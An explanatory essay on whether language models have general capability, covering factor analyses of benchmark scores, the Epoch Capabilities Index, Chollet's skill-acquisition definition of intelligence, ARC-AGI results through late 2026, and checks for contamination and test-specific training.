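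Psychologists still disagree about what causes the general factor in people. One explanation, which Krakauer traces to Thomson in 1916, is that different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities and each test draws equally on a random 80 of them. Any two tests will share about 64, so their scores will correlate at about 64/80 = 0.8, even though no single general ability exists. Another explanation, *mutualism*, is that abilities help each other develop, as reading helps someone learn history.

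### The general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, common sense and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Their general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for people. They suggest that the limited range of tests may have inflated their figure somewhat, since all 12 used text and none tested spatial ability. Near-copies of the same model could also inflate it, so they cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, though larger samples gave similar results.

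Other early studies found more than one dimension. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and predicting the next word. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that three components captured about 97% of the variance. The first was roughly an average of all the tests, and the second emphasised mathematics and coding.

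Two studies used scores from the same public leaderboard, Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a standard check supported a single factor. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports the same result from a July 2026 snapshot. Zhu's main analysis covers 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Each configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting.

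| Study | Systems | Tests | Variance captured by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 33% (factor) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (factor) |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% (component) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% (factor) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (component) |
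| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% (component) |

The existence of a large first factor is more certain than the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used five factors for 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to test sets that are too narrow. According to Zhu, the rule for when to stop adding factors matters as much as the data.

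In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the first component captured about half the variance in benchmark scores and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Models that scored high on the second component were good at agentic tasks and weak at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

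The second component was only about as large as random data would produce, so it is weak evidence of a separate dimension. It also differs from those in other studies. Krakauer's second component, for example, separated school arithmetic and coding from harder mathematics and science. The first component looks much the same across studies, but the second seems to depend on which models and tests the researchers included.

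### Why correlated scores do not establish general capability

The correlations rule out the possibility that each model specializes in a different test. If each of 12 systems scored 100 on its own test and zero on the other 11, every pair of tests would have a slightly negative correlation, about −0.09.

But a collection of specialized programs can produce the same pattern as a general system. Suppose a firm sells basic, standard and premium software bundles, each with separate programs for translation, arithmetic and chess. Every program is better in the more expensive bundles. Scores on the three tests will then correlate strongly across bundles, and one factor may account for nearly all the variance, even though no bundle can do anything except those three tasks.

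A general factor describes differences within a population, so its size doesn't measure how general any one member is. A thousand copies of a perfectly general system would all score the same on each task, so there would be no differences to analyse and no general factor.

Language models resemble the software bundles in that developers usually train larger models on more text about almost everything. That alone could make scores correlate. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models from the same developer, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. When Kearns adjusted for model size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size.

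Release dates have a similar effect. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, because the newer ones are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, a similar adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could have been zero.

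Fairly strong correlations remain after adjusting for either size or date, so neither explains the whole pattern. The remaining correlations could come from a shared ability or from something else that raises many scores together, such as better training data.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why more training raises so many scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and do so because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts its second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. In that world, forecasters should not expect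 progress on a new kind of task until someone pays for it.

The choice of tests also favours a general factor, because an ability that every model lacks can't count against it. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything, so researchers have to leave the test out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the example of two early models, GPT and GPT-2. Both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is far more capable. Similarly, a factor analysis of GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have to drop long-term memory storage, the one domain in which both scored zero.

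Researchers also exclude most specialised systems. If a chess test and a chess engine were added to one of these tables, the engine would come first in the chess column and have a zero or a blank in all the others. One such row among hundreds would barely change the factor, and in practice the inclusion rules would keep it out. Zhu kept only models with scores on at least eight of 13 benchmarks, and Epoch AI requires at least four scores before it rates a model. Such rules make the estimates more stable, but they also limit the data to systems that can already attempt several kinds of test.

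### The Epoch index and scores that depart from the pattern

A general score can still help an observer by giving a prediction to compare with a system's actual results. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues describe the method, which they first applied to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

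σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α_b is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score about 88%, and a model one unit below should score about 12%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI now rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. It keeps adding benchmarks, including seven it announced in July in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

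The index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, so it can't be evidence for that claim. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false and chose it for simplicity. It still works fairly well, with predictions that accounted for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

Zhu ran a stricter test with four benchmarks of economically useful work, such as professional tasks and customer service. He predicted the scores on each one from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%. A general score therefore predicts well how a language model will do on another benchmark of a familiar kind.

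Large errors in the predictions can reveal specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google had optimised their models for different things.

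Claude's advantage in software engineering has lasted, but its weakness in mathematics may be disappearing. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's general index with separate indices for the two subjects. Most generations of Claude scored higher on the software engineering index than on the general index. In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general index.

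Broadly capable models can depart modestly from the scores their other results predict, but a much larger departure would be stronger evidence of tuning. Suppose a model's other results predict a score of 55% on a coding test, and such predictions are usually within 5 points. A score of 58% is within the usual error, but a score of 90% needs an explanation. If the model also beats its predictions on other coding tests, its developers probably specialised it for coding. If it beats the prediction only on this test, they may have tuned it for the test, or the answers may have been in its training data. A better harness could also raise the score, so the observer should compare models under the same conditions.

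It is best to calculate the expected pattern without the model under suspicion, because an unusual model can distort a small sample. In Krakauer's set of 19 models, leaving out DeepSeek V3 rotated the first component by 5.6 degrees, while leaving out any one model rotated it by 1.9 degrees on average.

Fitthe pattern is much weaker evidence than a departure from it. If a developer prepares a model for every benchmark in the table, all its scores will rise together and the model will fit the pattern. Epoch AI suggests checking whether the general dimension also predicts results on an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

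## Tests of learning unfamiliar tasks

An examiner who can't tell which existing tasks are unusual for a model can write new ones and measure how quickly the model learns them. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the case for such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a system's skill at a task reveals little about its intelligence unless we also know how it got the skill.

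### How developers can buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance, for example by building in knowledge. If an engineer works out how to solve one type of IQ-test question and writes the method as a program, the program will answer every question of that type, but its answers show only the engineer's intelligence.

The other way is to provide unlimited practice. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and respond to a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough examples it could play very well, but it could generalise only to situations that closely resemble the stored ones.

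OpenAI Five, a program for the team battle game Dota 2, played the equivalent of 45,000 years of matches and beat top human players. But it could handle only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet argues that skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines, because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that also apply to other tasks. He concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence in a machine unless the task is to learn a broad range of other tasks.

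### Chollet's formula

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is higher the less prior knowledge and practice a system needs to become good at new tasks. In simplified form, his formula is

Intelligence = average over tasks of GD / (P + E).

Each quantity is a share of the shortest program that would do the task well enough. P, for priors, is the share the system contains before it practises. E, for experience, is the share it gets from practice, counting only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system. GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing after combining the untrained system with the shortest program that gets all the practice examples right.

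Chollet gives an example of a program that fits its practice examples but fails on a new one. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails if the next number is −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the answer of the nearer one would get it right.

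Suppose two office systems learn to fill in a new customs form, and both end up getting 95% of forms right. One is a specialist that came with most of the customs rules built in, while the other is a generalist that had to learn much more on its own.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 |
| Specialist | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 |

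The two have equal skill, but the generalist scores over 13 times as high. The gap widens if the next task is planning delivery routes. If the generalist does as well as before, its average stays at 1.5. If the specialist never learns to plan routes, the second task adds nothing and its average falls to about 0.06. (The full formula also weights each task by its value and the skill it requires, and allows for the chance that training fails.)

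Nobody can calculate these figures for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a task. Nobody can say exactly how much a language model already knows about customs forms either. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on a test that lists the knowledge it assumes.

Under the formula, a system that already knew how to do nearly every office job would score low on those jobs because it would have almost nothing left to learn, even though it would still be useful to an employer. Skill-acquisition efficiency is most useful for predicting how a system will perform when the work changes or when a task is too new for anyone to have prepared the system for it.

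### Puzzles with a few examples

Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. In one task a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle, and in another the answer is the shape that appears most often.

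The puzzles apply the formula only roughly. Each task has its own rule and only a few examples, to limit experience. To limit the advantage of prior knowledge, the tasks assume only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as the idea that objects persist, small numbers and simple geometry. Of the 1,000 original tasks, 200 were private so that developers could not solve them in advance. Chollet acknowledged that he had not measured the tasks' generalisation difficulty or shown that scores predict anything outside the test.

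People find the puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. Language models did badly for years. In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet said the best score rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training tasks, but both scores come from a test set of 100 private tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

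ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the tests, released a harder set of puzzles in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes the new set, which keeps the grids but requires more reasoning, for example by applying several rules in sequence. People take about 300 seconds on a new task, compared with 30 seconds on an original one.

Models have now nearly mastered both sets. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from November 2026, scored 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's results table. The foundation suspects that training on huge numbers of similar puzzles has helped recent models. If so, some of their skill comes from that practice rather than from a general ability to learn unfamiliar tasks.

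### Games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet suggested a better format, in which the test-taker would keep trying new examples and getting feedback, and the score would depend on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is closer to that idea. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a set of 135 small video games, 110 of which are private.

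The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt for AI models states that they are playing a game and should win, but includes no instructions on how. A player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The games have several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

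The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried not to imitate existing games. They also checked that the games differed from each other, and considered two games too similar if a single program could play both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate programs. They used simulations to check that random play would rarely succeed, except on the easy opening levels.

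Ten members of the public tried each game without practice, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this test, and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the baseline is h and the model takes a actions, its score for the level is

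S = (h/a)².

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. Squaring the ratio penalises players that try things blindly until something works. Official tests, however, stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions. The model in the first example would have to stop after 50 actions and would score zero. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore (10/50)², or 4%.

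Later levels count more toward the score. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15. A model that completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%, however quickly it plays.

Descriptions of the scoring differ because the foundation changed it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten players and that a model got no credit for beating it. The April version of the *ARC-AGI-3* report uses the median and allows up to 115% on a level, though no more than 100% on a whole game. (The formula printed in the report caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow about 132% on a level.)

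### From under 1% to 100%

When the test came out, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. That is very low even allowing for the squared formula, since a model could get that score by completing only the first level at the human pace in about one game out of 13 and failing everything else. By November, three companies had models that scored above 97%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
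|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), provider's harness | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100% |

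The two September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, only the notes the model saves carry over between requests, while the other harness also preserves its reasoning. The November figures come from ARC Prize's results table, which doesn't name the harness. The table lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so the November figures are probably better compared with the September score of 99.9% than with the 62.7%. GPT-6.2's 100% is the highest possible score.

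The table also shows that scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were a poor guide to scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In July, GPT-5.6 was slightly ahead of Opus 5 on the puzzles, with 92.5% against 90.4%, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on the games. In the autumn, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 83.9% and 81.7% on the puzzles, but 72.4% and 2.6% on the games. Differences in harness could account for part of these gaps.

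A model may score low on the games because it has trouble with pictures and space, not with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026), a text-based test of discovering the rules of games, investigates this with versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games that use short strings of text instead of grids. The copies are inexact because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial. The foundation thinks that seeing the screen is not the main obstacle, since a model that failed one game could play it well once people had given it a strategy.

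### How the successful models played

ARC-AGI-3 records every action, so researchers can study how a model reached its score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays by the two models, along with their written reasoning. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% and Opus 4.7 only 0.18%. The *ARC-AGI-3* report attributes the failures of early models partly to how they explored, revised their hypotheses and planned under uncertainty.

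GPT-6 Astra wrote down what it learned about a game as compact logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. ARC Prize regards this as a key feature of its play. For example, a player might record that a blue block slides until it hits a wall and that touching a red cell restarts the level. It can then work out a route from these rules before moving, whereas a player without them has to try routes on the board and waste moves on wrong turns.

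The record of Astra's actions fits this explanation. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. With the standard harness, more reasoning before each move also saved enough moves to lower the total cost of running Astra. It scored 62.7% for about $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting and 38.6% for about $48,000 at the medium setting.

Opus 5 used notation before Astra did. In July, The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had translated tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. Opus 5 also solved five games that no model had solved, four of them at least as efficiently as humans. The summer's two best performers therefore used similar methods.

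That suggests, but doesn't prove, that the notation caused the improvement. A more capable model might write better notes and play better for some other reason. Researchers could test the notation's effect by preventing a model from using symbols in its notes and measuring how far its score fell, or by giving Astra's notes to a weaker model.

### What a near-perfect score establishes

A score close to 100% on private games is strong evidence that a model can learn some unfamiliar tasks quickly. A lookup table couldn't reach that score unless somebody had obtained the games in advance, and a program that tries moves at random would run out of actions. The score is also a higher standard than "human level" suggests. A person who completes every level but needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25%, and many of the volunteers did not finish the games they tried.

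The score is weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's sense, because it counts actions, which reasonably measure practice within the game, but doesn't measure the knowledge a model brings. The games may assume only core knowledge, but a language model has also read about programming, geometry and thousands of video games. A person who had spent years playing puzzle games would have a similar advantage. Developers could also have trained a model on many invented games of the same general type. The foundation tries to guard against this by making the private games different from the public ones.

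Counting actions also leaves out the cost of thinking. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. The foundation paid its volunteers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved. At those rates, each game a person solved cost about $20. The comparison is rough, and prices for AI tend to fall, but a system can match people in the number of actions while using far more resources.

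Chollet and his colleagues at the foundation define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of that range. According to ARC Prize, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Most of the volunteers' attempts lasted less than ten minutes, whereas someone learning to manage a warehouse gets feedback over months, some of it misleading, and has to remember what they learned in the first week.

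The foundation made this point before scores were high. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer it hired for the project, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving the test would not mean AGI had arrived, but that an unsolved test would show that it had not. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports Chollet's view that any rapid improvement would still be real progress towards AGI. Scores then rose from under 1% to almost 100% in less than six months, which is real progress by the standard he had set. The foundation has called it a step change in what models can do.

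The foundation describes the gap between current AI and human-level AGI as a moving target, which needs new tests as models improve. It can replace a test that covers too little of its definition of AGI without changing the definition. If the definition changed each time a test was solved, critics could rightly object that no result would ever count as success. However, the foundation has not said when it would stop introducing new tests. A natural point would be when people who try to write tasks that are easy for humans to learn but hard for AI no longer can.

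How long each test lasted gives some idea of how close that point is. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, until o3. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2% on it in June 2026, about 15 months later. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. Three tests are too few to extrapolate from, and the next one may be harder because it will cover different abilities. ARC Prize is considering how to test for open-ended innovation and self-improvement in AI.

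### Hassabis's 1911 test

Games with invented rules make most of a model's knowledge irrelevant. Another approach is to leave the relevant knowledge out of the training data. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) describes a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

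In terms of Chollet's formula, the 1911 cutoff limits what the system can already know, and the generalisation difficulty is very high. Many of the necessary ideas existed by then. Einstein had published special relativity and had argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. But nobody had combined these ideas into a theory of gravity, so a system that did so could not have copied the answer if its training data really stopped in 1911.

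It would be hard to make sure of that. An old book may have a modern preface, and a library may have misdated a later document. The examiner could also accidentally give the answer away, since asking how matter might curve space and time already supplies the central idea. A fair test would need questions that a physicist could have asked in 1911, such as why Mercury's orbit doesn't quite match Newton's predictions.

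Failure would reveal little about generality, because almost every person who has ever lived would fail too, including most of the physicists alive in 1911. The system might also fail because too little text from before 1911 exists to train it well. Success would show remarkable ability in physics, but not whether the system could learn to run an office.

A larger set of easier problems would give a clearer result. An examiner could collect several hundred discoveries from the years just after the cut-off, in chemistry, medicine, engineering and other fields, and record how many the system could reach from the earlier evidence. The easier ones would show whether it had learned enough from the old texts for the harder ones to be a fair test. Covering many fields would also test whether it could make discoveries outside physics.

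## Specialised systems that score well on general tests

A test of learning no longer measures learning if the system has already practised its tasks. A system that could never run an office might still score well because it has memorised the answers, trained on very many similar tasks, or been built for the test's format. Each cause needs a different check, and a private test set reliably catches only memorised answers.

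### Memorised answers

Researchers call a test *contaminated* if its questions and answers are in a model's training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 300 of a test's 400 public questions and can work out 40% of the other 100. It gets 300 + 40 = 340 right, or 85%. On a private set of equally hard questions it would score 40%, and the gap between the two scores would reveal the memorisation.

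ARC's official scores come from private tasks for this reason, but a model may still have seen a great deal of ARC's public material. The ARC Prize Foundation found a sign of this while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's files store each colour as a number, and the foundation's prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour. Yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which *ARC-AGI-3* quotes. Those are the colours that ARC assigns to these numbers.

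This is good evidence that ARC material was well represented in Gemini's training data. But the model could have learned the colour code from public files and from programs people wrote for the puzzles, so this isn't evidence that it had memorised any private answers.

### Training on similar tasks

A developer who never sees the private tasks can still prepare a system for them if they resemble the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple method. A model invents puzzles in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating the cycle can produce millions of puzzles. The foundation suspects that this kind of training has helped recent models on the first two ARC tests, perhaps without their developers intending it.

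A rough calculation shows why keeping the test private doesn't help much here. Suppose the puzzles use 10,000 kinds of rule, all equally common, and a developer generates N puzzles at random. The share of private puzzles whose kind of rule has already come up in training is about

1 − e^(−N/10,000).

That share is 10% after 1,000 generated puzzles, 63% after 10,000 and over 99% after 50,000. By then, a system that had learned each kind of rule separately would look as if it could learn almost any new one. But if the private puzzles used kinds of rule that the developer's generator never produced, the share would be zero however many puzzles it made. The foundation also concludes that designers need private tests that differ in kind from the public examples.

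More training puzzles don't guarantee a better score, though. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) further trained a small puzzle-solving model from NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won the ARC competition in 2025. Training on 1,920 real puzzles raised its average score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks from 29.0% to 31.7%. They also generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, but training on these brought no further gain.

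The generated puzzles may have been too unlike the real ones. Their grids were about twice as large, and the answer had the same shape as the starting grid in only 10% of cases, compared with 70% in ARC's public evaluation tasks. The model may also have had little left to gain from generated puzzles, since NVARC had already used 3.26 million training samples. Either way, the result doesn't rule out the foundation's suspicion about much larger models.

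### Solvers built for the format

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, with two attempts at each. Training and testing it took a little over four hours on one graphics chip.

The model's vocabulary has 14 symbols, ten for the colours and four for things like the end of a row. Each symbol comes with coordinates for its place in the grid, so the model doesn't have to work out the layout. The engineers trained it only on ARC material, which they expanded by recolouring, rotating, reflecting and enlarging the grids. The training material included the worked examples from the evaluation tasks, but not the answers the model had to find.

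Anyone who knows this system's design can see that it is narrow, since it cannot read an invoice. An observer with only the scores could easily miss this. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a general-purpose model, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in ARC Prize's results table, less than a third of the small model's score.

The small model's score fell to about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, but general models also score much lower on this harder set. Beam 1.0, from the company Reflection, scored 74.0% on the first set and 23.5% on the second. These comparisons are rough because Cognizant used public tasks and the foundation's scores come from hidden ones. A fall on a harder test suggests specialisation only if it is clearly larger than the fall for general systems that started at a similar level.

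Some solvers don't use neural networks. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program called AlexNot that searches for short rules to fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. Case and Danger also made a version that finds equations in scientific and business data, so the method has uses beyond puzzles, but people had to adapt it.

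The ARC Prize 2026 competition attracted much stronger entries than the 2025 one. Nguyen and Trinh, who took part, explain that each entry had to solve 240 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks in 12 hours, or three minutes per task, on four graphics chips without internet access. The winning score in 2025 was 24.03%, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. In the 2026 results, which the foundation released on 4 December, Yi-Chia Chen, competing for the Austrian Fields Model Initiative, scored 91.25%, and four teams passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

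Winning a puzzle competition doesn't prove that Chen's system is a specialist. The team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (Gerer, 2026), says the system uses open-source AI, which could include a general language model. Chen also came second in the separate competition for the ARC-AGI-3 games, 1.4 points behind the winner. But the team could have entered a different system there, so that result shows more about the team than about any one system.

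Nguyen and Trinh's best entry shows how a general model can become more specialised for a competition. They started with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model whose layers each contain 512 "experts", small networks that handle different parts of the work. To save memory, they cut these to as few as 296 per layer, choosing which to keep partly by checking which ones the model used on ARC's training tasks. The entry scored 56.67%. The removed experts may have mattered for other kinds of work, which a puzzle score doesn't measure.

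The competition allows such tailoring. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet has ruled out harnesses custom-made for the test for the foundation's official scores of general models. The same percentage is therefore better evidence of general capability on the official list than in the competition.

### Changing familiar questions

A perturbation test changes details of a known task to see whether a system still performs well. For example, a question about Anna's 12 apples might become one about Omar's 17 pears. GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 study, used templates to make such variants of school maths problems. It found that language models' success was brittle under small changes, as *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) notes.

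A lower score on the new versions may be due to chance, because language models don't always perform the same way from one run to the next. Beger and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice on 400 tasks. It passed 185 in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 in both. An examiner who looked only at the 39 tasks it passed in the first run and failed in the second might have thought something had changed.

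It is better to count changes in both directions. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model gets 12 right only in the original version and 3 right only in the altered one. If the alteration made no difference, each of these 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that at least 12 of them would be losses is

(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2^15 ≈ 1.8%,

where the numbers in brackets are the ways to get 12, 13, 14 and 15 losses. Chance is then an unlikely explanation. The examiner still has to make sure that the new questions aren't harder, since 17 × 23 takes more work than 10 × 20.

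A *counterfactual* test goes further and changes the rule itself. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 15 = 42. In base 9, where one carries at nine instead of ten, the answer is 43. A system that answers 42 has probably fallen back on familiar arithmetic, which is more informative than a random mistake. It may also have misunderstood the instruction, so the examiner should first ask something easy, such as which number comes after 8 in base 9. (It is written 10.)

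The test-taker must also have a fair chance of working out the new rule. Beger and colleagues had models write programs for ARC puzzles and tested them on a much broader range of grids, where only about 3% of the programs succeeded. In one puzzle, all the examples were three cells wide, but the broader version allowed any width. A person would have little reason to expect that either, so Beger and colleagues based their main results on grids that stayed close to the examples.

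### Using one rule in five ways

PotARCin keeps ARC's puzzles but changes what the test-taker has to do with each rule. After seeing the usual examples, a model has to do five things:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- make up a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

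Each one takes place in a fresh conversation, and a model passes the task only if it gets all five right. Cognizant's solver would fail every task because it can't write a program.

Beger and colleagues tested five language models on the 400 public training tasks from ARC-AGI-1. The models produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the tasks, but passed all five parts for only 21% to 58%. The models' ranking also differed between the two measures.

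| Model | Right grid on the ordinary test | All five parts right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% |

Kimi scored lowest of the five models on the ordinary test, but did about as well as Claude on the broader one. Claude may have had more training on the ordinary format, since its developers reportedly trained it on these tasks. However, Beger and colleagues think other leading models probably had similar exposure.

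Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent parts would pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5). To allow for this, Beger and colleagues took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed every part, and compared asking five more questions of different kinds with asking five more of the same kind. Questions of different kinds exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and questions of the same kind did so in 20.2%, so repetition alone would have revealed most of the failures. Without the part where the model makes up an example, the figures are almost the same, at 15.0% and 14.4%.

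The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-5.4 was unreliable than that it had learned only one use of each rule. Models also sometimes wrote a correct program for a rule and then broke the rule in another part, but people make slips like this too, even with rules they have learned.

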